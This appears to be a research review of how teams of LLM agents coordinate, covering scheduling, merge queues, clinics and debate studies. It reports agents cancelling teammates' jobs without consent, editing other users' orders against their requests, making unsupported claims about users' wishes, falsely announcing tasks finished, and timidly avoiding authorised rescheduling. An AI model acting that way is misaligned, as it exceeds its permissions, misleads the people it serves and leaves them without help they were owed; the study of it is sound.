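Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent takes responsibility for setting priorities. The incentives fit this reading, since an agent that withdraws its own user's jobs hurts that user and helps everyone else. It could cancel other people's jobs, because the cluster doesn't check who owns them, but that would be intrusive. Leaving everything running causes no argument until the budget is gone. The result resembles a stall, because the night ends without the team deciding which jobs to drop.

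Larger teams also started later and used more tokens on jobs that never finished, and these wasted tokens were the factor most closely associated with their lower scores. But the larger teams worked on different scenarios, so team size was not the only difference. The simulation's clock may have contributed too. When one agent chose to wait, the clock moved forward by up to an hour for every agent, and the night lasted only about 15 hours. A few agents that kept waiting could have used up much of the time their teammates had to act.

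Some agents did impose priorities on others. Those running on GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max stopped or cut back teammates' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The interference helped the group much as a leader might, but without the agreement of the people whose jobs were affected. Sonnet 5 judged whether the jobs' owners had consented, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones.

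### Adding a leader to the budget team

Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, to teams running on the two Claude models. The leader either advised the other agents or was the only agent that could make changes to jobs. The adviser still had some authority, because the users had told their agents to go along with its decisions. Teams with either kind of leader beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the optimum. When the leader was also told to rank jobs strictly by their value relative to the resources they used, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not.

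The leader had better instructions than the coordinator, which weakens the comparison. The leader's opening message set a 15-minute limit for deciding and included the warning that "an even split that finishes nothing helps nobody". The coordinator's message ended with "Do your best for everyone". With the leader's instructions, a coordinator or a leaderless team might have done better too. Many runs with Sonnet 5 also failed for technical reasons. In one of the main conditions, 121 of 200 runs with four users had to be left out.

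The leader was also told to release any reserve before it was too late to use it, and the agents were told not to reopen the leader's decisions. Together, these two instructions changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The main benefit apparently came from having an agent whose job was to choose.

### A priority order for the merge queue

The merge queue makes it easier to separate the effect of the leader from the effect of the instructions. A merge queue controls the order in which code changes enter a shared program. Four users each want a change fixed and merged before a release deadline, but every change must pass tests on one or two shared machines, and there isn't time for all four.

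In the hardest scenario, the agents have 105 minutes on one machine, but the four changes need 130 minutes of testing. Priya's change closes a security hole, two customers need Elena's for their launches on Monday, and Noah's stops files from becoming corrupted. Owen's mostly matters for a tutorial due later in the month. The best plan is to drop Owen's change and merge the rest.

Across all three scenarios, the coordinator merged the more valuable change first in 97 to 100 per cent of pairs, compared with 19 to 49 per cent for peer teams. Merging in the wrong order does the most harm when time is shortest, so the repairs differ most in the hardest scenario.

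| Value merged in the hardest scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Peer team | 65% | 55% |
| Leader with no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Leader, and everyone knows the priority order | 45% | 67% |
| Leader, priority order, and the last change is dropped at once | 95% | 96% |
| No leader, but agents know the priority order | 97% | 67% |
| No leader, priority order, and the last agent must stand down | 83% | 95% |
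| No leader, but agents must agree on an order themselves | 81% | 58% |

A leader with no guidance made the result worse. Paliskara and colleagues don't establish why, but the agents may have lost testing time while they waited for directions. Even when everyone knew the order, a leader was not always enough, because an agent at the bottom of the list could still start its tests and occupy the machine for work that had no chance of finishing.

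A leader who immediately dropped the last change solved this problem, but teams with a clear priority order could do about as well without a leader. Over the three scenarios, teams with that leader merged 97 per cent of the possible value with either model. Without a leader, Opus 5 teams that knew the order reached 96 per cent, and Sonnet 5 teams that also had the rule about standing down reached 98 per cent. The leaderless figures are for the better version for each model, chosen after the fact, and each condition with a priority order had only four or five runs per scenario. The results support the view that the order matters more than the leader, but they are not enough to rank the best repairs.

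A release manager outside the team set the order, having already decided whose change mattered least. The improvement was smaller when the agents had to work out an order themselves. Opus 5 teams reached 100 per cent in the hardest scenario when their instructions also defined a change's value as the harm a delay would do to its user, divided by the testing time the change still needed. Sonnet 5 teams stayed at 59 per cent with the same definition. Agents might instead vote on the order or bid for testing time, but Paliskara and colleagues tried neither.

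### How shared resources lock up

The teams in the merge queue usually got something merged, but in Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiment with philosophers and forks, agents could block one another so completely that nobody made progress. Those agents had instructions to maximise the whole group's meals, so the stalls show that agents can lock up a resource even without competing interests.

The researchers tested several instructions on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that got stuck most often. It got stuck in all 20 runs when the instructions gave the rules but no goal, and in 90 per cent of runs when they stated the goal. When the instructions also asked each agent to predict what its neighbours would do, the rate fell to 5 per cent, so the model could often avoid getting stuck if prompted to consider the other agents.

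Telling agents to pause sometimes before taking a fork ended the stalls, as the fixed order for picking up forks had done, but the group ate only 0.28 meals per step, compared with 0.73 under the fixed order. However, the fixed order led to the least equal distribution of meals of any condition in the study. The merge queue's priority order had a similar drawback, because the same user's change lost its place whenever time was short.

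Three rounds of messages prevented stalls just as well as a fixed order, but needed four to five times as many calls to the model. In those runs, agents did what they had announced 76 per cent of the time. Showing them the last three or five steps instead made no clear difference, and they still got stuck in 85 to 90 per cent of runs. An agent can't tell from a record of earlier collisions which of its neighbours will give way next time. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried these fixes on only one model, with 20 runs each, so other models may need different ones.

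### A clinic where agents know enough but don't act

In the clinic, the calendar is full and urgent patients call throughout the morning. Each caller has a separate agent, so a team has 17 to 52 agents. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move someone's routine appointment, then find that person a new one.

Dennis Ashfold, one of the simulated patients, takes the blood thinner warfarin. His dentist has just given him an antibiotic that can interact with it, and according to his chart, he needs a blood test on the same day he starts any such medicine. Patients explain everything in one call in half of the scenarios, while in the other half the facts are scattered. For example, Dennis asks only to move next week's test, and an hour later his daughter calls a different agent about her inhaler and mentions the antibiotic. The case then resembles a hidden profile, except that the agents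 also have to act on the answer.

| Urgent patients handled successfully | Facts together, peer team | Facts together, coordinator | Facts scattered, peer team | Facts scattered, coordinator |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6% | 89.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
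| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.3% |

When the facts were scattered among the agents, GPT-5.6-sol scored about 4 points lower with a coordinator and 36 points lower in peer teams, as the hidden-profile experiments would predict. Opus 5 teams did equally badly whether or not the facts were scattered, so missing information cannot be their main problem.

The logs support this. For 80 per cent of the patients with scattered facts whom Opus 5 teams failed to see in time, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run. That agent may have learned them too late, so a stricter measure is whether the agent handling the patient had them when it last acted. It did for 57 per cent of these patients. The figure was not much higher for patients seen in time, at about 69 per cent.

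Information mattered more for Sonnet 5. When they took their last action, its agents had all the facts for 38 per cent of the patients they missed, compared with about 86 per cent of those they saw in time. A team's main problem can therefore be either that facts don't reach the right agent or that the agent that has them does too little.

Agents rarely left the patients with nothing. Opus 5 agents tended to offer an appointment on a later day instead of moving a routine visit. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a place on the waiting list, advice on self-care or a referral to the emergency department. These answers sound helpful to the caller and don't change anyone else's appointment.

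The agents often chose the option that disturbed the calendar least, even though they had the authority to move routine bookings. At the start of the morning, every agent received an office memo with instructions to move a routine booking when another patient clearly needed the slot more. They had to inform the agent responsible for that booking but didn't need its permission.

Letting agents message each other did not solve the problem. In the runs that allow a comparison, silent teams did at least as well as peer teams with every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81 per cent of the time and peer teams 69.5 per cent. All the agents could read and write notes on patients' records, so silent teams could still share facts.

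Agents running on GPT-5.6-terra sometimes stopped replying. The simulation removed an agent after five empty replies in a row, which happened in 118 of that model's 120 silent-team runs. When the facts were scattered, at least 63 of 1,045 urgent patients called back but had their calls go to an agent that had been removed, and none of them got an appointment in time. These teams needed a way to pass an absent agent's work to another agent.

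### Standing instructions for the clinic

Paliskara and colleagues got much better results by rewriting the agents' instructions. Before an agent could offer advice or a later date, it had to reread the chart, look for a routine appointment it could move that day, and either book the slot or name a clinician who had said the patient could wait. An agent that heard something important about another patient had to act on it immediately. Agents also had to book an urgent patient before contacting anyone else.

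Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, and both rates were higher than either coordinator's. The agents could therefore do the work without a leader once they knew exactly what was expected of them. The coordinators, like the budget leader, did not receive the new instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a team is inherently better than one agent.

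The two models probably benefited for different reasons. Opus 5 did about equally well with all three sets of instructions the researchers tried, which had only the stricter booking rule in common. Sonnet 5 reached 82.9 per cent when the instruction to act on overheard information was replaced with one to stop searching for open slots. Sonnet 5 teams had been worse at getting scattered facts to the right agent, so it makes sense that the instruction about overheard information helped them more.

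### Bookings made before the messages arrive

In the last setting, agents for 4 to 16 users arrange a shared meal or trip, and one user has a special request. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius has coeliac disease, but he has asked the others not to buy him an expensive gluten-free meal, because two cheaper side dishes will do. With the side dishes, the order comes to $91.90. If an agent tried to help by adding the expensive meal, too little would be left for everyone else.

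The coordinators honoured such requests about twice as often as peer teams did, and silent teams rarely honoured them. The coordinators also did better in the nine scenarios where the request concerned safety, such as a request to eat early because of a medication schedule.

In 94 to 99 per cent of the runs that ended in an order or booking, another agent had sent the request to the agent that confirmed the purchase. But in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs had that agent received the message before it confirmed. An agent received new messages only after finishing what it was doing, and it could place the order before then. Teams honoured the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when it arrived in time, and 19 to 36 per cent of the time when it arrived too late.

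Late messages explain only part of the gap. Even when the request arrived in time, teams did worse than the two Claude coordinators, which honoured it 88 and 75 per cent of the time. Agents also changed one another's orders, and in 65 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model, at least one edit went against the special request. One Sonnet 5 run had 519 such edits. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made an unsupported claim about someone's wishes or circumstances. Opus 5 identified these claims, and no human checked its work. Paliskara and colleagues do not show that either behaviour caused the lower scores.

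In about 13 per cent of Opus 5 runs and 5 per cent of Sonnet 5 runs, the team never reached a decision, and nobody placed an order or made a booking. These runs count as failures to honour the request in the overall score, along with runs that ended in a bad decision. Most failures were bad decisions, in which an agent confirmed an order too soon or confirmed the wrong one.

Paliskara and colleagues compared repairs by repeating runs that had failed. Some of these runs would succeed on a second attempt by chance, so the researchers also repeated them without any change.

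| Failed runs that honoured the request when repeated | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader may confirm | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No confirming while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| Unread-message block, notes on orders, and approval from each agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Giving the final decision to a leader made almost no difference in meal ordering. The software already allowed only the agent that had opened the shared order to confirm it. Naming a leader changed which agent could confirm the order, but didn't make that agent read its messages first. With the computing budget, by contrast, no agent had taken on the job of choosing between users until there was a leader.

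The block on unread messages worked because the software enforced it. In a separate test, agents had house rules to consult everyone before ordering and to change other people's items only if those people's agents agreed. Success rose from 44 to 58 per cent for Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 per cent for Sonnet 5, still well below the coordinators. The share of Opus 5 runs that ended without an order fell from about 13 per cent to about 4. But agents made more than 90 per cent of their harmful changes to other users' items before hearing from those users' agents.

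Written instructions had been enough in the clinic, perhaps because one agent could carry out most of them alone. Following an instruction to consult others also depends on when they reply. The agents in the booking software worked at the same time and had a 21-minute limit, so even an agent that meant to wait could easily confirm too early.

### Separate calendars without a collapse

Agents that act for different people do not always do this badly. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave five assistants private calendars and had them schedule five meetings in turn, each with three of the assistants as participants. The participants exchanged messages and could also contact the other assistants, who could move earlier meetings out of the way. Each participant then chose a time without seeing the others' final choices, and the meeting went ahead only if all three choices matched.

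The assistants scheduled 77 to 93 per cent of their meetings, depending on the model and the version of the task. Every scenario had a complete solution, so the assistants failed to reach a workable decision on the remaining 7 to 23 per cent. The small teams and the software's separation of discussion from the final choice may have helped. Zou and colleagues compared the assistants with an exact mathematical solver but not with one language model acting for everyone, so their results don't show how much of the shortfall came from using separate agents.

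The meetings that did go ahead often disrupted people's plans more than necessary. Moving an errand added one to three penalty points, depending on its importance. In that version of the task, GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 1.49 more points per game than the best schedule, and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.24 more. The teams mixed different models, so these scores partly depend on an assistant's teammates. They also leave out meetings that never took place, which makes assistants that schedule fewer meetings look less disruptive.

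Sending more messages did not reliably help the assistants schedule meetings. When all errands cost the same, Qwen 3.6 Plus sent the fewest messages per scheduled meeting and scheduled 93 per cent of its meetings, the highest rate in the study. When the costs varied, it sent more messages than any other model and scheduled 79 per cent. What the assistants disclosed may have mattered more than how often they wrote. If an assistant stays silent to protect its user's privacy, the others may not know that a proposed time is especially inconvenient for that person.

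A coordinator avoids this problem only if everyone lets it see their private information. In the dinner scenario, it could read all four colleagues' health notes, including Darius's diagnosis. Real colleagues might prefer a worse dinner order to sharing those notes with an agent that works for the whole office.

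## Is specialisation itself the cause?

The agents in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments acted for different people and often knew different things. Nobody ran the same tasks with teams that lacked those differences, so the results can't show whether the differences caused the failures.

A direct test would compare how often four kinds of team stall on the same task: specialists with and without a leader, and identical agents with and without a leader. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so the claim that teams stall because they combine specialisation with the lack of a leader rests on indirect evidence, mostly from experiments in which every team had to produce an answer.

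Some of these experiments vary only the leadership. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations of single agents and teams, with and without a lead agent. But each configuration used only one model, and the main measure was task success.

### Personas with and without a leader

*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) came closest to the direct test. Its flat teams of three, five or seven agents discussed a question for two to four rounds and then took a majority vote. In its led teams of four or seven, a leader gave the others instructions, read their replies and made the final decision, even against the majority. Both kinds of team were tested with and without personas, which were short descriptions of a person's age, gender, ethnicity and occupation. The agents ran on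 four small models and answered questions about common sense, multi-step reasoning, social situations and hate speech.

Without personas, flat teams were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than led teams on average. Personas lowered accuracy by 1.35 points in flat teams and 0.3 points in led teams. The larger drop in flat teams is consistent with the claim about specialists, but the difference is only about one point. The experiment measured accuracy and could not detect stalls, because the vote or the leader always settled the question.

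The personas also differ from specialist roles, because an assigned age or ethnicity gives an agent no relevant facts and no separate goal. The leader, however, created something like specialists. It might tell one agent to look for counterexamples and another to focus on unusual cases, so agents in led teams had different roles even without personas.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. On questions about social situations, flat teams lead by an average of 9.5 points in the accuracy scores but by 0.9 in the statistical test.

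GPT-4o rated a sample of the conversations for qualities such as collaboration and reasoning. It gave flat teams with personas higher marks than flat teams without them, although the teams with personas were less accurate overall. So a discussion that looks like good teamwork is weak evidence of a good decision.

### Role prompts and the time to agree

In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) counted how often agents failed to agree. Two agents running on the same model labelled 579 passages from online maths lessons, deciding, for example, whether a tutor was giving an instruction or encouragement. Each agent had a bold, empathetic or balanced persona. If the two still disagreed after their discussion, a third agent chose the labels.

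On four of the six models, pairs of agents with different personas were less likely to agree immediately than pairs with matching personas. The effect was largest for a small Llama model, with an odds ratio of 0.54. At that ratio, if matching pairs agreed immediately 80 per cent of the time, mismatched pairs would do so 68 per cent of the time.

However, different personas did not make pairs significantly more likely to fail to agree on any of the five models with enough failures to test. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, roughly doubled to quadrupled the odds of failure. The failure rate also differed between models, at 21.7 per cent on the small Llama model and under 0.1 per cent on DeepSeek-R1 32B.

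In this experiment, giving agents different role prompts delayed decisions but did not prevent them. But a bold agent has no more reason than an empathetic one to prefer a particular label, so the result may not apply to a security agent told to reject risky designs.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) separated the effect of giving agents personas from the effect of making those personas different. They tested 23 open models using teams of three agents. For each model, they ranked all 19,600 possible trios from a list of 50 personas by how differently the model represented the three personas internally. They then compared trios from across this ranking with teams that had no personas.

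| Change in accuracy compared with no personas | Nearly identical personas | Most varied personas |
| :- | :- | :- |
| School maths problems | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
| Academic questions | −4.2 points | −1.3 points |
| Commonsense questions | −7.3 points | −4.4 points |

Personas made the three-agent teams less accurate, but varied personas reduced accuracy less than nearly identical ones did. Teams with more varied personas did not disagree more in their first answers, so giving agents very different descriptions may not give a team different opinions to reconcile.

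These personas were deliberately strange, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and more capable models lost less. A strong model with a sensible professional role might lose nothing. Still, the experiment is good evidence that not every loss in a team that uses role prompts comes from the variety of roles.

### Mixing the underlying models

Combining different models gives a team more varied training, which role prompts cannot do. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five methods of multi-agent debate, in which agents read one another's answers and revise their own. They ran the methods with four models on nine sets of questions. Each method beat a single agent reasoning step by step in at most a fifth of the comparisons. They proposed mixing different models within a debate to improve these results.

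The proposed remedy, Heter-MAD, picks a model at random each time an agent writes a message. It was tested with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B in four of the debate methods.

| Average accuracy by debate method | GPT-4o mini only | Llama only | Mixed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Society of Minds | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thoughts | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
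| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report improvements of 2.7 to 8.2 per cent, but they compare each mixed team with the average of the two single-model teams. A company could instead use the better model for every agent. Compared with that, mixing gained at most 2.4 points, and with AgentVerse it lost 1.7 points. The same agent could also run on GPT-4o mini in one round and Llama in the next, so the agents were not lasting specialists.

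Later studies have been less favourable to mixed debates. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that mixed teams of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only occasionally beat the best uniform team. Ferreira and colleagues added a comparison missing from Heter-MAD's tests, a vote among the same models without discussion. They had 80 teams of three different models debate for three rounds, and compared each team with a majority vote on nine separate answers from its members. The debates averaged 88.4 per cent and the votes 89.4 per cent.

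Using different models helped mainly because a vote over their separate answers could correct individual errors. Teams that mixed models did, however, also overturn 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams running on one model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that differences between models generally make a team rigid.

Groups that mix models may still take longer to agree. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents judge whether news claims were true. They tried every ratio of GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and let each group continue until it was unanimous or had completed ten rounds. Mixed groups took more rounds than uniform groups, and groups with a GPT-4o majority were more accurate.

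A formula partly determined these times. After the agents had stated their views and their confidence, software calculated each agent's new position:

s = [αpy + (1 − α)Σp_j y_j] / [αp + (1 − α)Σp_j]

Here y is 1 if the agent calls the claim false and 0 if it calls it true, p is its confidence, and the sums cover its neighbours. The agent's position becomes "false" if s is at least 0.5. Han and colleagues set α to 0.75, which gives an agent's own view three times the weight of a neighbour's.

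Suppose one agent says "false" with confidence 0.9 and its six neighbours say "true" with confidence 0.6. Then s is 0.675 / (0.675 + 0.9), or 0.43, and the software switches the agent to "true" even if the neighbours' arguments haven't persuaded it, whereas a real specialist could keep objecting.

Han and colleagues also tested mixed teams with a central agent, but that agent always decided after one round. The experiment therefore measures delay only in the leaderless teams and can't show whether a leader would prevent stalls.

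### When members can act differently

Some teams do better when each member decides for itself. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito (2025) simulated rescue drones that had to choose which disaster zones to visit as conditions changed. The drones in a team ran on the same model, but their role prompts ranged from identical to conflicting. The roles included priorities, such as reducing casualties or travel costs, so role and objective varied together. Some teams voted on one zone and all went there, while in others the drones talked and then each chose its own zone.

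| Disasters contained in time | Vote on one zone | Each drone chooses |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Identical prompts | 67.1% | 91.8% |
| Two or three roles | 66.1% | 96.8% |
| Conflicting roles | 70.6% | 96.9% |

Role differences helped when each drone chose for itself, and conflicting roles did no visible harm when the drones voted. How the drones decided mattered much more than their roles. Even drones that chose zones at random contained 75.4 per cent of disasters, more than the teams that voted, because a vote sent every drone to the same place.

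Wu and Ito argue that moderate disagreement works best. They measured how far each drone's choice was from the group's average choice, and found that coverage peaked when this distance was about 2 to 3.5 squares. For example, two drones that choose zones six squares apart are each three squares from their average. But drones have to spread out to reach separate disasters, so the best distance may depend largely on where the disasters are.

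The study measured coverage and how long a drone took to reach a serious disaster, not how long the team took to agree. Its results are more relevant to work that members can divide among themselves than to a joint decision, such as choosing a single sign-in system.

### What identical agents get wrong

If specialisation were the main cause of bad group decisions, teams of identical agents should largely avoid them. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten copies of one model, so none of the four kinds of difference was present. The agents answered hard maths or academic questions over three rounds. In one condition, they read all their teammates' answers before revising their own. In another, each agent reviewed only its own work. In both conditions, the most common answer became the team's answer.

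| | Agreement, with discussion | Agreement, working alone | Accuracy, with discussion | Accuracy, working alone |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 83.5% | 73.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 67.6% | 46.5% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 42.3% | 55.2% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic | 90.1% | 81.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic | 79.6% | 64.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
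| Ministral-3-8B, academic | 83.5% | 84.1% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

Agreement here means the share of agents that gave the most common answer. Discussion raised agreement for Qwen and Llama on both sets of questions but did not make any of the teams more accurate. Llama's losses in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

Qwen agents scored 63.2 per cent on the maths questions after reading solutions to unrelated problems, which was better than they did after reading their teammates' answers to the same problem. When they saw two teammates' answers instead of nine, the rate at which they adopted the most common answer fell only from 73.4 to 69.4 per cent. That rate also counts agents that were right to follow the majority, so it overstates harmful conformity.

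The Ministral teams failed differently on maths. After reading their teammates' work, agents abandoned a correct answer 70 per cent of the time, and the teams agreed less than before. On average, only about four of the ten agents shared the most common answer. Each team still reached a decision because the most common answer won, but many would have had none if the rule had required a majority.

Bertalanič and Fortuna did not test mixed teams, so their results can't show that specialists would have done better. Other evidence suggests that mixing models only partly reduces excessive agreement. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that discussion reduced the variety of creative work even when each of five agents used a model from a different family.

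### Comparing the four kinds of difference

The evidence is uneven across the four kinds of difference, and the last two rows of this table draw on experiments from earlier sections.

| Difference | Time to agree | Failure to agree | Quality of the decision |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Role prompt | Longer on four of six models (Borchers and colleagues) | No clear increase (Borchers and colleagues) | Slightly worse with personas, but not because they differ (Ferreira and colleagues) |
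| Underlying model | Longer (Han and colleagues) | No comparison with uniform teams | Close to the best uniform team, sometimes better (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Private information | No comparison with uniform teams | Rare in groups of people | Much worse on hidden profiles |
| Objective | No comparison with uniform teams | 5 to 13 per cent of group bookings with Claude models | Worse than a single-agent coordinator |

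Splitting information between agents has the clearest effect on accuracy. In Li and colleagues' study, agents that each had only some of the facts did far worse than agents on the same model that had all of them.

Conflicting objectives are the most plausible cause of stalls, because they give agents a reason to keep disagreeing after they have shared everything they know. They are also the least well tested difference between agents. The agents that failed to make bookings had different users, separate information and delayed messages, and no comparison isolates the effect of conflicting objectives.

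### An experiment that would isolate the cause

The sign-in case could be used to make the missing comparison. Every team would run on the same model, have the same facts in total, and choose among the same three designs. The company's tests would determine the right answer.

| Team | Role prompts | Facts | Objective |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Uniform | None | Everyone has all of them | Pass the company's tests |
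| Different roles | Security, cost and usability | Everyone has all of them | Pass the company's tests |
| Different information | None | Each specialist has one private fact | Pass the company's tests |
| Different objectives | None | Everyone has all of them | Protection, low cost or ease of use |

Another team should have three agents with the same role prompt. Without this control, a researcher could mistake the effect of giving agents any role for the effect of giving them different roles, as Ferreira and colleagues' results show.

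Each team would also need a fourth agent with the shared brief and the company's overall aim. This agent would be an ordinary member in half the teams and would lead the other half by directing the discussion and proposing a decision. Including it in every team would keep the effect of leadership separate from the effect of team size.

All four agents would have to agree within six rounds, whether or not they had a leader. A leader that could decide alone would change the decision rule and make a stall almost impossible, so it should be tested separately. That test should include leaderless teams whose software picks the most popular design at the deadline, to separate the effect of the leader's judgement from the effect of having a way to end the discussion.

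The researchers would record each agent's private choice before the discussion and after every round, along with the number of rounds and the final decision, so that they could distinguish a stall from a bad compromise or a false consensus. They should also count technical failures separately. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, some discussions exceeded the models' input limits, and the agents returned empty answers. These errors at first made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting, but correcting them almost eliminated the gap.

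The most informative result would be how much more a leader helps specialists than it helps identical agents:

(specialist stalls without a leader − specialist stalls with one) − (uniform stalls without a leader − uniform stalls with one)

Suppose a leader reduces stalls from 30 to 12 per cent among agents with different objectives, and from 10 to 8 per cent among identical agents. The reductions are 18 and 2 percentage points, a difference of 16 points. If the reductions were equal, the difference would be zero, and the lack of a leader would be a problem for any team, not just for specialists.

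Small experiments would miss many real differences. Detecting a rise in the stall rate from 10 to 20 per cent would take about 200 runs of each team, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect. The runs should cover many different decisions, since a result from 200 repetitions of one sign-in case might be peculiar to that case.

After testing each difference alone, the researchers could combine them. An agent with both a private fact and a conflicting objective might withhold the fact, which neither difference would cause by itself. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with a different model for each agent. If only the teams with conflicting objectives stalled, a company could keep its specialists and their separate knowledge but give them all the same goal.

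## Do the same failures appear in long, open-ended work?

Building a sign-in system takes hundreds more decisions than choosing one, and agents keep working while some of those decisions are unsettled. A team can then fail without any visible deadlock if its members repeat finished work, wait for parts that never arrive or write code that doesn't fit together. Studies of long tasks have found all of these problems, but they seldom track who disagreed with whom, so most of their evidence is about poor coordination rather than stalled decisions.

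### Failures in the transcripts

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 traces (records of what agents wrote and did) from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Five are especially relevant to how a team shares information and finishes its work.

| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
| :- | :- |
| Repeating steps | 15.7% |
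| Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.8% |

The percentages are shares of the failures, not of the runs. Withholding information accounts for only about one failure in 120, although agents in hidden-profile experiments regularly leave out decisive facts. One reason may be that a transcript shows only what agents wrote, so a reader can't spot a missing fact without knowing that some agent had it. The designers of hidden-profile tasks know which facts each agent has.

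The agents may also have had less information to withhold from each other. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in the systems behind this taxonomy shared a workspace and an orchestrator, a component that directs them. It argues that some of the 14 failure types, including repeated steps, require a shared process and don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own context. Separate agents have other problems, such as "undiscovered capability", where a team never finds out that one of its members could do a job.

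Agents stopped too early half as often as they failed to recognise that they had finished. A team that carries on after finishing can reach its time limit and look stalled, even if its members agree about everything.

Authority made some difference. In ChatDev, a framework in the study that imitates a software company, giving the chief executive agent the final say raised task success by 9.4 per cent. The study's models included GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so its failure rates are out of date. Its list of failures is still a useful guide to what can go wrong.

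### Specialists that need one another

Newer models also have trouble when no member can do the whole job. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of 3 to 20 agents into an online role-playing game with 100 tasks written by people. In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have 25 rounds to make a magic staff from five sticks and a bead. The wizard has the bead, but a log yields only four sticks, so the lumberjack must supply at least two logs. Each agent can take one action per round, and sending a message counts as an action.

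| Model | Tasks completed | Average share of each task's goals met | Messages per task |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 71.5% | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 62.7% | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 62.6% | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 43.5% | 7.5 |

Teams often completed part of a task but did not finish it. GPT-5 Mini agents sent the most messages, and in failed tasks they spent 26 per cent of their actions on messaging. DeepSeek agents usually sent their first message in round five, whereas the other teams started in the first or second round.

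Shu and colleagues also used a language model to trace each success backwards and find the actions that contributed to it. They report that fewer than a third of all actions did, even with Gemini 3 Flash. Failed tasks score zero in that figure, however much useful work the agents did. In tasks that Gemini teams completed, about 61 per cent of actions contributed.

To find out what communication was worth, Shu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash in several other arrangements.

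| Arrangement | Tasks completed |
| :- | :- |
| Team with a plan written by people, but no messages | 17.6% |
| Team with no messages | 22.9% |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Ordinary team | 52.0% |
| Team with one agent that reads all messages and coordinates the others | 60.0% |

The ordinary team did much better than the single agent, whereas Paliskara and colleagues' single-agent coordinators beat their peer teams. The limit on actions probably explains much of the difference, because ten agents can take 480 actions in 48 rounds and one agent can take only 48.

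The smaller gaps in the table are less reliable because they probably come from only 35 tasks. Scores of 22.9 and 28.6 per cent are impossible with 100 tasks but match 8 and 10 out of 35, and Shu and colleagues describe a set of 35 tasks elsewhere. The ordinary team completed 19 of those tasks, and if the comparisons used this set, the team with a coordinating agent completed 21.

The shared plan apparently did not help, although that difference, too, amounts to about two tasks. Shu and colleagues suggest that without messages, agents could not check their teammates' progress or repair the plan when one of its assumptions failed. A woodworker told to wait for logs may wait until time runs out if the lumberjack has gone to the wrong forest. An agent without a plan might look for something else to do.

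Messages didn't always keep the agents up to date. Of 61 communication errors in the Gemini runs, 23 were stale or redundant messages, such as a question about sticks for a staff that the wizard had already made. In another ten, an agent mistook its own role or asked the wrong teammate for materials. In seven others, an agent announced that the task was finished when it wasn't.

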